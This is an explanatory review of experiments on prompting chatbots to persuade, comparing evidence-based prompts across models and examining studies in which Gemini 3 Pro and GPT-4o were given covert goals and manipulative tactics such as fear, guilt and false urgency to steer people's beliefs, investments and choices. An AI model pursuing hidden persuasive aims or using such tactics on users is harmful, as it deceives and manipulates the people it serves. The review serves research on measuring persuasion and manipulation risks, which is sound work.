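The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Those models might need the evidence instruction less than GPT-4o did, or they might make better use of it.

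## Whether an instruction to use facts helps every model

Of the prompts tested in Britain, the evidence prompt worked best, with models released by spring 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le, tested the same instructions, word for word, with newer models and American participants. Averaged across the models, the instructions were not clearly more persuasive than a plain prompt, and they made OpenAI's models clearly less persuasive.

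### Two experiments in the United States

Chen, Kalla and Le ran their first experiment in August 2025 with 12,988 Prolific users. Chatbots running on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4 argued either against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, or for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The second experiment, in November, had 6,157 participants and covered the same two issues, but used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. This time the chatbot always opposed the participant's starting view. In both experiments, each chatbot received either a plain prompt or the evidence prompt at random, and the survey moved participants on after 500 seconds of conversation.

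Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale. For the main results, Chen, Kalla and Le used these ratings to classify each person as siding with the chatbot or not. An effect of 20 points means that 20 more people in every hundred sided with the chatbot than in the control group, most of whom watched a short unrelated video.

Across all the models, the evidence prompt did slightly better on the minimum wage (13.9 points against 13.3 in the first experiment, 14.0 against 13.7 in the second) and slightly worse on tuition (19.6 against 21.0, then 15.8 against 18.4). Chance could easily explain all four differences. The results for single models vary much more:

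| Model | Plain prompt | Evidence prompt | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 | 1.6 |
| *Second experiment* | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 | 6.0 |
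| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 | 4.6 |

Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that the effect of the evidence prompt depends heavily on the model. They report that it helped Claude and Grok, hurt GPT and had mixed results with Gemini.

### How much of the variation is noise

The last column, which assumes the two prompts' errors are independent, only partly supports that conclusion. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1's loss is 2.7 times its standard error, while none of the gains is much larger than its standard error. In the second experiment, even GPT-5's loss of 9.4 points is less than twice its standard error.

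But the errors in the second experiment are misleadingly large for comparing the prompts, because they include the variation from persuasion working much better on some issues and sides than on others. Under the plain prompt, for example, GPT-5 had an effect of 10 points when it argued against lower tuition fees and 28 points when it argued for a higher minimum wage. That variation affects both prompts, so comparing them on the same issue and side removes most of it.

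In the appendix's figures, GPT-5 did worse under the evidence prompt in all four combinations of issue and side, by 2.6, 6.8, 8.2 and 22.0 points. For arguments against the minimum wage, the appendix lists a standard error of 1.5 points for GPT-5 with both prompts combined, and the same error for each prompt alone. Half as many people should give an error about 1.4 times as large, so the errors for single prompts are probably too small. For the second experiment, the next table instead doubles the error of the combined figure, which is roughly the error of a difference between two halves of a group. It also includes the results on the original five-point scale.

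| Model | Evidence minus plain, yes or no (standard error) | Evidence minus plain, five-point scale (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −4.4 points (1.6) | −0.10 (0.04) |
| GPT-5 | −7.8 points (2.1) | −0.20 (0.06) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.7 points (1.7) | +0.09 (0.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +3.1 points (2.1) | +0.16 (0.06) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 points (1.6) | +0.12 (0.04) |
| Gemini 3 | −1.3 points (2.1) | +0.08 (0.06) |
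| Grok 4, first experiment | +0.8 points (1.6) | +0.03 (0.04) |
| Grok 4, second experiment | +3.1 points (2.2) | +0.14 (0.06) |

The evidence prompt's loss with GPT models looks real, because it appeared with two models, in two separate groups of participants, and on both versions of the outcome. The gains with the other models are less certain. Chance could explain every gain on the yes-or-no outcome, but on the five-point scale the evidence prompt did better with all of these models, and several of the gains are at least twice their standard errors.

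The two outcomes can differ because the yes-or-no outcome misses many changes in opinion. If a chatbot argues against the higher minimum wage and someone moves from "strongly agree" to "agree", the yes-or-no outcome records no change.

The results give little evidence that Claude, Gemini and Grok differ from one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained at least as much as Claude Sonnet 4, and the six results that don't involve a GPT model vary no more than we would expect by chance. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that this prompt worked badly for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 but not for the other models.

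The average of those six results, with more weight on the precise estimates, is a gain of 0.094 on the five-point scale. That is 2.3 percent of the scale's four-point range, almost exactly the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found on their 100-point scale. The match is partly luck, and leaving out the GPT models after seeing their results inflates the average. Including them lowers the gain to about 0.9 percent of the scale. Still, most of the apparent conflict with the British result comes from the GPT models and the yes-or-no outcome.

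### Why GPT might have reacted differently

The same paragraph made GPT-4o more persuasive in Britain, so a trait shared by all of OpenAI's models can't be the whole explanation. No model appears in both projects, so the results could differ because of a change between GPT-4o and its successors or because of anything else that differed between the experiments.

GPT-5 may have become less persuasive with the evidence prompt because its default approach was already stronger than other models'. With the plain prompt, it was more persuasive than any other combination of model and prompt in the second American experiment, so any instruction that changed its approach risked making it worse. That explains why GPT-5 lost its lead, but not why it fell below every other model that had the evidence prompt. It didn't ignore the instruction, since an AI judge rated its use of named sources and numbers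 at 4.8 out of 5, up from 1.8 with the plain prompt.

Differences between the prompts may also explain the result. The British prompts shared the same general instructions, but the two American prompts did not. The plain prompt included instructions to reply concisely and without formatting, and a note that the model needn't say everything at once. The evidence prompt had none of this, and it added a canvasser's role and an instruction to hide the aim of persuading. The American comparison therefore tests several changes at once, including the instruction to use facts.

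Length is the change most likely to matter. In the second experiment, GPT-5 wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation, compared with 562 to 769 for the other models. People typed a median of 50 words to GPT-5 and 68 to 82 to the others. At 240 words a minute, reading GPT-5's side would take more than half of the 500 seconds. Without the request to be concise, GPT-5 may have given people more statistics than they could take in, while Claude kept its replies manageable. This is only a guess, because the published word counts combine the two prompts. Nobody can check whether GPT-4.1 did the same, because a technical fault stopped the survey from recording its conversations.

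A simple test would be to add the evidence paragraph to the American plain prompt and change nothing else. If GPT-5 still became less persuasive, the instruction to use facts would be a much more likely cause.

The choice of issues may also matter. A prompt that helps on average across hundreds of issues, as in Britain, could easily fail on two of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 6.1 and 8.9 points from the evidence prompt on the two sides of the minimum wage, but lost 1.3 and 1.6 on the two sides of tuition. This pattern doesn't hold across models. Grok 4 had its largest gain, 7.0 points, when arguing for lower tuition fees, which counts against the explanation that the minimum wage is a more factual subject.

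The two projects also ran in different countries, so neither can compare the countries directly. Americans may already have heard most of the usual facts about the minimum wage, leaving a chatbot fewer new ones to offer. But that would better explain a smaller gain for every model than a large loss for GPT alone.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is consistent with the British result but doesn't settle the disagreement. The researchers asked the human persuaders how they had argued. In 71 percent of the conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. But the persuaders chose their own methods, so those who chose facts may have differed in skill from the others or had different partners.

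### Forbidding facts

Other researchers have used the prohibition design, telling a model not to use facts. One of the earlier studies that Chen, Kalla and Le contrast with their own used this design and never tested an instruction to use more facts. They suggest this as a second reason why their results differ from earlier work.

The design was first used on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo discuss a conspiracy theory with each of 2,190 believers, using evidence that addressed the person's own reasons. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect remained two months later. A follow-up, *Just the facts*, divided 1,297 people among eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4 to find out which part was responsible. The effect remained despite most of the changes.

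GPT-4 was ineffective at debunking when it couldn't use facts and evidence, according to the replies to reviewers in the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), an election study that borrowed the debunking experiment's design. It told more stories and used more metaphors instead. The versions that made no difference are less informative because, with about 160 people in each and a standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more.

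Conspiracy theories are also well suited to factual arguments, because a believer has usually made a specific claim about what happened, which evidence can contradict directly. Someone's choice of candidate depends partly on values, so banning facts might make arguments about candidates lose less of their persuasiveness.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an instruction to use facts helps every model. The study recruited 1,530 people before the Canadian federal election and 2,118 before the Polish presidential election. Each participant named the policy issue that mattered most to them and discussed it with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

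There was no control group. The effect is the difference in final preferences between people who talked with one candidate's chatbot and people who talked with the other's, adjusted for their initial preferences. A difference of 10 points could mean that each chatbot moved people five points toward its candidate, so these figures aren't directly comparable with effects measured against a control group.

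| Prompt | Canada: gap in points | Poland: gap in points | Change from baseline (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.0 | 9.9 | |
| No facts | 4.2 | 2.2 | Canada −5.9 (−9.3 to −2.5); Poland −7.7 (−11.8 to −3.7) |
| No personalization | Not tested | 8.4 | −1.6 (−6.0 to 2.9) |
| Non-specific | Not tested | 8.1 | −1.8 (−6.3 to 2.7) |

Banning facts removed 59 percent of the gap in Canada and 78 percent in Poland. Banning personalization made no detectable difference.

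The results for voting intentions are less consistent. In Canada, the chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 9.8 percentage points compared with the chatbot supporting Mark Carney, and the ban reduced this effect by 6.9 points. The corresponding effect on intentions to vote for Carney was 8.4 points. The ban reduced it by 4.1 points, but this reduction could be due to chance. In Poland, the ban had no clear effect on first-round voting intentions.

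Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). People on their guard may dismiss a flattering metaphor more readily than a checkable claim. If so, the ban would reduce persuasion less in ordinary conversations where people aren't told to expect it.

### Why a ban and an instruction can give different answers

Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment shows why their results don't imply that telling a model to use facts makes it more persuasive.

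The baseline's detailed directions already told the model to be "fact-based" and to use metaphors. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who later wrote the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), raised this problem when they reviewed the study.

The non-specific prompt is much closer to a plain one. It gave the model the same goals and information about the participant, but no advice about facts, respect or metaphors. It produced a gap of 8.1 points. Adding all the baseline's advice raised the gap to 9.9 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while banning facts reduced it to 2.2. Facts therefore seem to have mattered a great deal, but asking for them, along with the baseline's other advice, added little or nothing because the models were already using them. AI judges found that the two prompts led to similar strategies, except that the baseline produced more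 storytelling.

The confidence interval is wide, so a real benefit is possible. The baseline's advice could have added as much as 6 points to the gap or taken away nearly 3. This experiment could not have detected an effect the size of the British one.

Even if an instruction does increase the number of facts, the extra ones may be worth less than the first few. In this invented example, a model uses five facts when nobody tells it how to argue:

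| Facts in the conversation | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 (facts banned) | 3 points |
| 5 (plain prompt) | 8 points |
| 15 (moderate instruction) | 9 points |
| 40 (strong instruction) | 7 points |

The ban lowers persuasiveness by five points, the moderate instruction raises it by one, and the strong instruction lowers it by one because the reader gets tired. All of these results could be true of the same model, so GPT-5's loss under the evidence prompt is compatible with a large loss under a ban.

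A strategy may be useful even if banning it doesn't make a model less persuasive, because the model may have replaced it with another that works equally well. Personalization in the Polish experiment could be an example.

### Whether a ban damages the whole conversation

Chen, Kalla and Le raise the more basic objection that forbidding facts may make a model worse at everything. The loss of persuasion would then be weak evidence that facts themselves persuade. A reviewer of the election study had the same worry and called the prompt "extremely lobotomizing".

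The prompt's wording partly supports this. Lin and colleagues told the model not to use facts, rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations or any persuasion based on reasons. They also told it to focus on the candidate's qualifications while avoiding specific facts about them, which the reviewer thought would confuse even a person. A conversation under this prompt therefore lacks arguments as well as statistics.

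In their reply, Lin and colleagues published examples of what the models wrote. One compares Carney to a captain steering a ship through rough water, and then to a gardener. The text is coherent and on topic, so the ban didn't make the model write nonsense. But it is rather empty, and a voter who had asked a pointed question about living costs might well feel that it hadn't been answered. Lin and colleagues also report that the ban nearly eliminated facts and evidence and greatly reduced two other strategies, answering objections in advance and encouraging people to think an issue through. Some of the loss in persuasion could come from the reduced use of those two strategies.

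The ban on personalization provides a partial check. Like the ban on facts, it was long and emphatic and told the model that it was part of a research study. It also stopped the model from adapting to what the person said. Yet it lowered persuasion by only 1.6 points, about 6 points less than the ban on facts did, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A heavy-handed prohibition therefore doesn't automatically ruin a conversation. It remains uncertain how much of the loss from the ban on facts is due to the missing facts and how much to the loss of the reasoning that normally comes with them.

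Lin and colleagues suggest refining the prompts so that each one removes a single strategy. They also suggest using instrumental variables, a statistical method that could use the random assignment of the ban to estimate the effect of the facts themselves. The method would work only if the ban affected persuasion solely through facts, and their own counts of strategies show that the present ban does not meet this condition. A narrower ban, on statistics and named sources but not on reasons, would come closer to meeting it. An experiment could compare this narrower ban with a plain prompt and with a weaker and a stronger version of the evidence instruction, using the same length limit for all four. This would show how much a model's usual facts contribute and whether asking for more of them helps.

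## Naming manipulative tactics compared with stating only the goal

Telling a model to use facts asks for more of what it already does. Models use manipulative tactics less often in their ordinary replies, so naming those tactics should change a conversation more. Google DeepMind tested this with its model Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments, one for each combination of three countries (the UK, the US and India) and three subjects (public policy, finance and health), with 10,101 people in total.

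### The three groups

Two of the three randomly assigned groups talked with Gemini for at least five turns. In both, the model had a covert goal, such as turning the person against a policy or towards a riskier investment fund. One prompt, called the tactics prompt here, also told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. The other, the goal-only prompt, named no tactics and told the model not to deceive the person or invent misinformation. The researchers looked for eight tactics, which broadly play on fear, guilt, distrust or social pressure, or rely on false promises and false urgency.

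The third group read six short information cards that also favoured one side. Comparing a chat with the cards therefore shows only whether the model persuades better than one-sided written information.

In the policy experiments, people rated their support for a proposal, such as allowing police to use live facial recognition, from 0 to 100 before and after. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between two invented funds, one safe and one risky. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements.

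### How often the model used the tactics

An AI judge labelled every reply in the policy conversations and found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 percent of replies under the tactics prompt, compared with 8.8 percent under the goal-only prompt. The tactics instruction therefore more than tripled the rate, although the judge still detected no tactic in most replies.

The reliability of those percentages depends on the judge, which Akbulut and colleagues tested in several ways. It was right 94.8 percent of the time on clear examples labelled by two to five university experts. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57.3 percent of the time. Because the first set had no borderline cases and the second had no obvious negatives, the judge's accuracy on ordinary conversations probably lies between the two figures.

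In a small further check, experts agreed slightly more with the judge (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15) than with lay raters (−0.046), where 0 is chance agreement. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge's labels reflect a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople's do, but 0.15 is very low. A tripling is unlikely to come from labelling error alone, though the exact rates could easily be wrong.

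### Effects on beliefs

The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who began neutral or on the model's side moved at least half of the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale. They counted a belief as changed if someone who began on the other side crossed the midpoint.

The results come as odds ratios against the cards. The odds are the number of people who changed divided by the number who didn't. For strengthened belief in finance, 316 people changed and 328 didn't under the tactics prompt, against 99 and 489 with the cards:

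$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{316/328}{99/489} = 4.76$$

That doesn't mean 4.76 times as many people changed. The shares were 49 and 17 percent, a ratio of just under three.

| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Tactics | Odds ratio, goal only (95% CI) | Odds ratio, tactics (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73) | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) |
| Policy, changed | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
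| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 (2.71 to 4.61) | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) |
| Finance, changed | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |
| Health, changed | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |

In policy, the two prompts did not differ significantly on either measure. In finance, the tactics prompt did better than the goal-only prompt on strengthened belief, but not clearly better on changed belief. Its largest advantage, 14 points, was on changed belief in health. It also did better on strengthened belief in health, but only because the goal-only prompt did worse than the cards there, while the tactics prompt matched them.

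The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other users. That makes both prompts look weaker in health than in finance, but it can't affect the comparison between the prompts.

The phrase "no consistent difference" understates the results on beliefs, because a larger share of people changed their beliefs under the tactics prompt than under the goal-only prompt in all six comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues did not combine the subjects, but pooling their published counts, with more weight on the more precise results, gives an odds ratio of about 1.28 in favor of the tactics prompt, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.16 to 1.41. If half the people under the goal-only prompt changed their beliefs, about 56 percent would under the tactics prompt. The six results differ by somewhat more than chance would explain, so this average shouldn't be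 read as the effect in any one subject.

### What else differed between the prompts

Naming the tactics may not have produced this advantage. Only the model given just the goal was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. The two groups therefore differ in at least two ways, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

The ban on making things up may have mattered. The tactics prompt had its clearest advantages in finance and health, where the products were fictitious, and none in policy. A model knows many true arguments about a real policy, but it knows only what the prompt contains about an invented supplement, so under the ban it would soon run out of things to say.

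People's ratings of the chatbots also fit this explanation. On health, they rated the goal-only chatbot 2.78 out of 5 for being knowledgeable and the tactics chatbot 3.32. On policy, the scores were almost the same (4.32 and 4.36). People also found the goal-only chatbot more repetitive on health. The researchers suggest that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health topics may have kept it close to the information in its prompt, which would make both health chatbots duller. An extra instruction not to invent anything could have made the goal-only chatbot even duller.

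This is a guess, and it fits finance less well because the ratings there differed much less. The ban may also have reduced the goal-only model's use of manipulative tactics, in which case the rise from 8.8 to 30.3 percent overstates the effect of naming them. An experiment could test this by adding a third prompt with the same covert goal, no named tactics and no ban on deception. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset with a similar design, in which chatbots were told to use manipulation tactics, to persuade, or simply to be helpful. The users were simulated, so the dataset can't show which instruction changes people's minds.

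### Frequency and success

DeepMind's researchers distinguish propensity, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. They conclude that propensity doesn't reliably predict efficacy. Their main evidence is the policy result, where the tactics prompt tripled the rate of manipulation but didn't significantly increase belief change.

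That result is weaker than it looks, because the data are compatible both with tactics that do nothing and with tactics that work fairly well. If every conversation had five replies and tactics appeared in them independently, about 84 percent of conversations under the tactics prompt would contain at least one, compared with 37 percent under the goal-only prompt. If a single appearance made someone 10 points more likely to change sides, the tactics prompt would lead by 4.7 points. The observed lead on changed belief in policy was 3.4 points, with a confidence interval from about −3 to 9, which includes both zero and 4.7.

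The researchers also measured the frequency of the tactics only in policy, because they had validated the judge only there. Their results therefore don't show how much more often the model used the tactics in finance and health, where the tactics prompt did gain an advantage.

A second piece of evidence comes from comparing conversations with and without each tactic. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while blaming other groups and casting doubt on the people and institutions around the person were associated with more. If some tactics help and others backfire, their total count would be a poor predictor of success.

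But the model chose when to use each tactic. It may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting, in which case their resistance would explain the correlation and the appeals to fear did not make the argument less persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues present this analysis as exploratory and did not correct for testing many combinations. They also revised the correlations after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) says only that certain tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes and that how they do so needs more research. To measure the effect of each tactic, researchers would have to assign tactics at random, one per group.

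### A closer comparison with GPT-4o

A smaller experiment avoids the main confound. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical choices with GPT-4o. Some chose a product, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones.

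Two of the three chatbots had the same hidden goal of steering people to a particular harmful option. They also had the same scoring system for success and the same directions for reasoning about the person's beliefs and weaknesses. The only planned difference between them was that one also received a list of established manipulation tactics. The third chatbot was neutral and tried to help.

| Share of choices that shifted to a harmful option | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
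|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives slightly different financial figures for the first two chatbots (35.8 and 62.3 percent), but the list of tactics added nothing under either set of figures. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough for a chatbot to do harm, even without expertise in manipulation.

The hidden goal clearly mattered. The evidence against the list is weaker, because each group had only about 39 people making three choices each. Even if those choices were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be around 13 points. People's ratings of the options hint that the list helped in financial choices and hurt in emotional ones. Even without the list, the chatbot was instructed to consider the person's vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy, which may have led it to many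 of the same tactics.

The list of tactics may have made the chatbot's manipulation easier to notice. In the financial group, 28.9 percent of people who talked with the manipulative chatbot that had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 percent of those whose manipulative chatbot had no list and none of those who talked with the neutral chatbot. With so few people, the difference between the two manipulative chatbots could be due to chance. Still, people who notice a tactic could become more guarded, which could keep additional manipulation from being more successful.

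### Petitions and money

DeepMind's participants also had chances to act. After the policy task, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about £3 or $3 (180 rupees in India) to a campaign group. After the finance task, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a further bonus on their chosen investments. After the health task, they could ask for advice about their supplement or trade bonus money for a trial of it. Participants learned only afterwards that the organisations and products didn't exist.

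| Action | Cards | Goal only | Tactics | Odds ratio, goal only (95% CI) | Odds ratio, tactics (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25 (1.06 to 1.48) | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) |
| Donate | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.98 to 1.58) | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
| See a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45) | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) |
| Invest the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 (1.16 to 1.63) | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
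| See a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05 (0.85 to 1.29) | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) |
| Pay for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

None of the six differences between the prompts was significant, and the largest was 2.4 points. For petitions, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 5.6 points, and less for smaller ones. Naming the tactics could therefore still have a small benefit. In health, the prompts differed by 14 points on changed belief, but there was no gap close to that size in what people did about the supplement.

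Some of these actions are also loose measures of persuasion, because someone who rejected the model's advice could still invest the bonus in a portfolio of their own choosing. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely than British or American ones to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to act. Those comparisons combine all three groups, so they don't show whether naming tactics worked better in one country than another.

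The British petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used real campaigns and ordinary persuasive strategies. The choice of strategy also mattered less for actions than for attitudes in these experiments. In the first, the evidence prompt raised support for a petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200, but they raised signing by similar amounts, about 12 and 13 points respectively. In the second, the menu prompt raised signing most, by 23.7 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would sign and 20.6 for leading them through a series of small commitments. With about 1,000 people per prompt, chance could explain the differences among those three.

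One reason for the split may be that attitudes and actions changed in different people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes moved mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Supporters don't have much need for a better argument and may only need a prompt to sign.

Talking with a persuasive model modestly increased donations. In the first petition experiment, people who had done so gave the campaign 8 pence more on average from their study bonus, and in the second, such people were 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a 25-pence donation to it. Effects can be larger when the conversation is about giving itself. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI persuaders raised charitable giving more than professional canvassers did, by 14.7 percent of a £1 bonus, though this compares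 AI with people and not one prompt with another.

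## What explains the differences between strategies

Random assignment can show that one prompt persuaded more people than another, but not which part of the conversation was responsible. A model prompted to use storytelling, for example, may also give fewer figures, write shorter messages or sound less like an expert. In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that prompts made models more persuasive largely by leading them to state more facts.

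### The information-density argument

Information density here means the total number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in one conversation, regardless of how many words it uses. For example, "Fares covered 14 percent of running costs" counts as a claim, but "many people use buses" is too obvious to count.

The argument has four steps:

1. A computer assigned the prompts at random, so the people who received each prompt were alike to begin with.
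2. GPT-4o read 668,823 messages that the models had written and extracted 466,769 claims.
3. For each of the eight prompts in each of the four sets of conversations, the researchers calculated the average number of claims and the average final agreement.
4. They compared these averages. Prompts that produced more claims also produced more agreement, with a correlation of 0.77 (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim went with another 0.30 points of agreement (0.23 to 0.38).

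The third step matters because individual conversations would be misleading. Someone interested in the subject may stay for ten turns, and so hear more claims, and may also be easier to persuade. Averaging over randomly assigned prompts removes that problem.

The researchers then widened the comparison to everything they had randomized, including the model, its post-training and personalization. They predicted the number of claims in each condition and tested how well these predictions explained persuasiveness. The predictions accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and for 75 percent among models post-trained by their developers.

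GPT-4o's counts seem reliable enough for this purpose. On 198 messages, they correlated at 0.87 with the average count of two professional fact-checkers, though all the messages came from a single model. The pattern was the same when the researchers used participants' agreement that they had "learned a lot" instead of the counts. This is a good check on the counts, but it tests the explanation only weakly because people who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to say they learned a lot.

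The interval around the correlation is very wide, partly because there were only eight prompts. The evidence prompt was also an outlier. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o averaged 27.8 claims under it and 9.4 under the rest. An outlier this far from the other points has a large influence on the slope of a fitted line, so the correlation may depend heavily on this one prompt, which produced the most claims and persuaded the most people.

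### Testing the slope on particular models

If each claim adds 0.30 points, GPT-4o's increase of 18.4 claims should have added 5.5 points to the effect of its conversations. The effect rose from 11.84 points to 15.37, a gain of 3.53, or about two thirds of the prediction.

The same calculation works for every model in Study 3. "Other prompts" here means the average of the seven prompts besides the evidence prompt.

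| Model | Claims, other prompts | Claims, evidence prompt | Predicted gain | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 | 10.9 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 22.3 | 4.20 | 5.02 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 | 27.8 | 5.53 | 3.53 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 | 35.3 | 6.66 | 2.81 |

All four models became more persuasive, as they should if the argument is right. The observed gains have margins of error between 1.2 and 2 points, so chance could explain why the gains for GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o differ from the prediction. The two models that made the most claims fell short of the prediction most clearly, which would make sense if the thirtieth fact in a conversation adds less persuasion than the fifth.

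Other results fit the slope less well. Under the other prompts, Grok-3 made ten more claims per conversation than the older GPT-4o but was only half a point more persuasive, while the slope predicts a three-point difference. Hackenburg and colleagues present as further support their finding that using a reward model to choose replies raised both claims and persuasion in the Llama models. But persuasion rose by 2.32 points, and the slope predicts only about 0.35 from the 1.15 claims added. Most of the gain must have come from something else in the chosen replies.

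### What changes along with the number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues randomized the prompts, not the claims. The evidence prompt also told the model to use analogies, break complex information into small pieces, answer common misconceptions and present its material authoritatively. Any of these could persuade people, and the slope would credit the claims with the result:

$$\text{measured value per claim} = \text{true value per claim} + \frac{\text{effect of everything else}}{\text{difference in claims}}$$

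Suppose a prompt adds 15 claims worth 0.10 points each and also makes the model sound more expert, which is worth another 3 points. Dividing the total gain of 4.5 points by 15 gives 0.30 points per claim, three times the true value.

A similar problem affects the other end of the ranking, where the deep canvassing and moral reframing prompts had the model begin with questions. A turn spent asking questions contains few facts, but also few arguments of any kind, so the number of claims may partly measure how much of the conversation the model spent arguing.

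An experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* comes closer to testing quantity directly. All the AI persuaders had the evidence prompt, but the researchers randomly assigned some participants to an AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as elite human debaters. Its replies averaged 55 words instead of 294 and took 92 seconds to arrive instead of less than one. The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and persuasion fell by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5).

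Differences in the assigned role, method or number of turns can't explain the drop, because both versions had the same strategy and nearly the same number of turns. The restricted AI made roughly one claim for every 30 words, while the other version made one for every 50, so the total number of claims seems to matter more than their density.

But the restriction changed length and speed as well as claims. Participants rated the arguments as weaker and said they learned less, with both ratings falling by nearly 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 to 7 points. When the researchers put words and claims into one statistical model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. This is some evidence that length isn't the whole explanation, although the researchers didn't vary words and claims independently.

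Confident wording may also explain some of the differences. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that models wrote longer and more complex messages than people, but that this alone could not account for the models' advantage. It suggests that other features, such as confident wording, also matter. The debater study found little sign that confident wording helped. Its AI persuaders used fewer emphatic words than the humans, and adjusting for emphatic and hedging words did not reduce the AI's lead.

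Even if the number of claims explains the differences, it could matter for several reasons. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. The debater study can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for prompt design, because if one well-chosen argument produces most of the effect, a model that finds it quickly could leave out the other 36.

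The explanation also applies only to attitudes. In the second petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the prompts people felt they had learned more from changed their attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.85 across the eight prompts. The correlation between how much people felt they had learned and signing the petition was −0.16, indistinguishable from zero.

### Reading strategies off the transcripts

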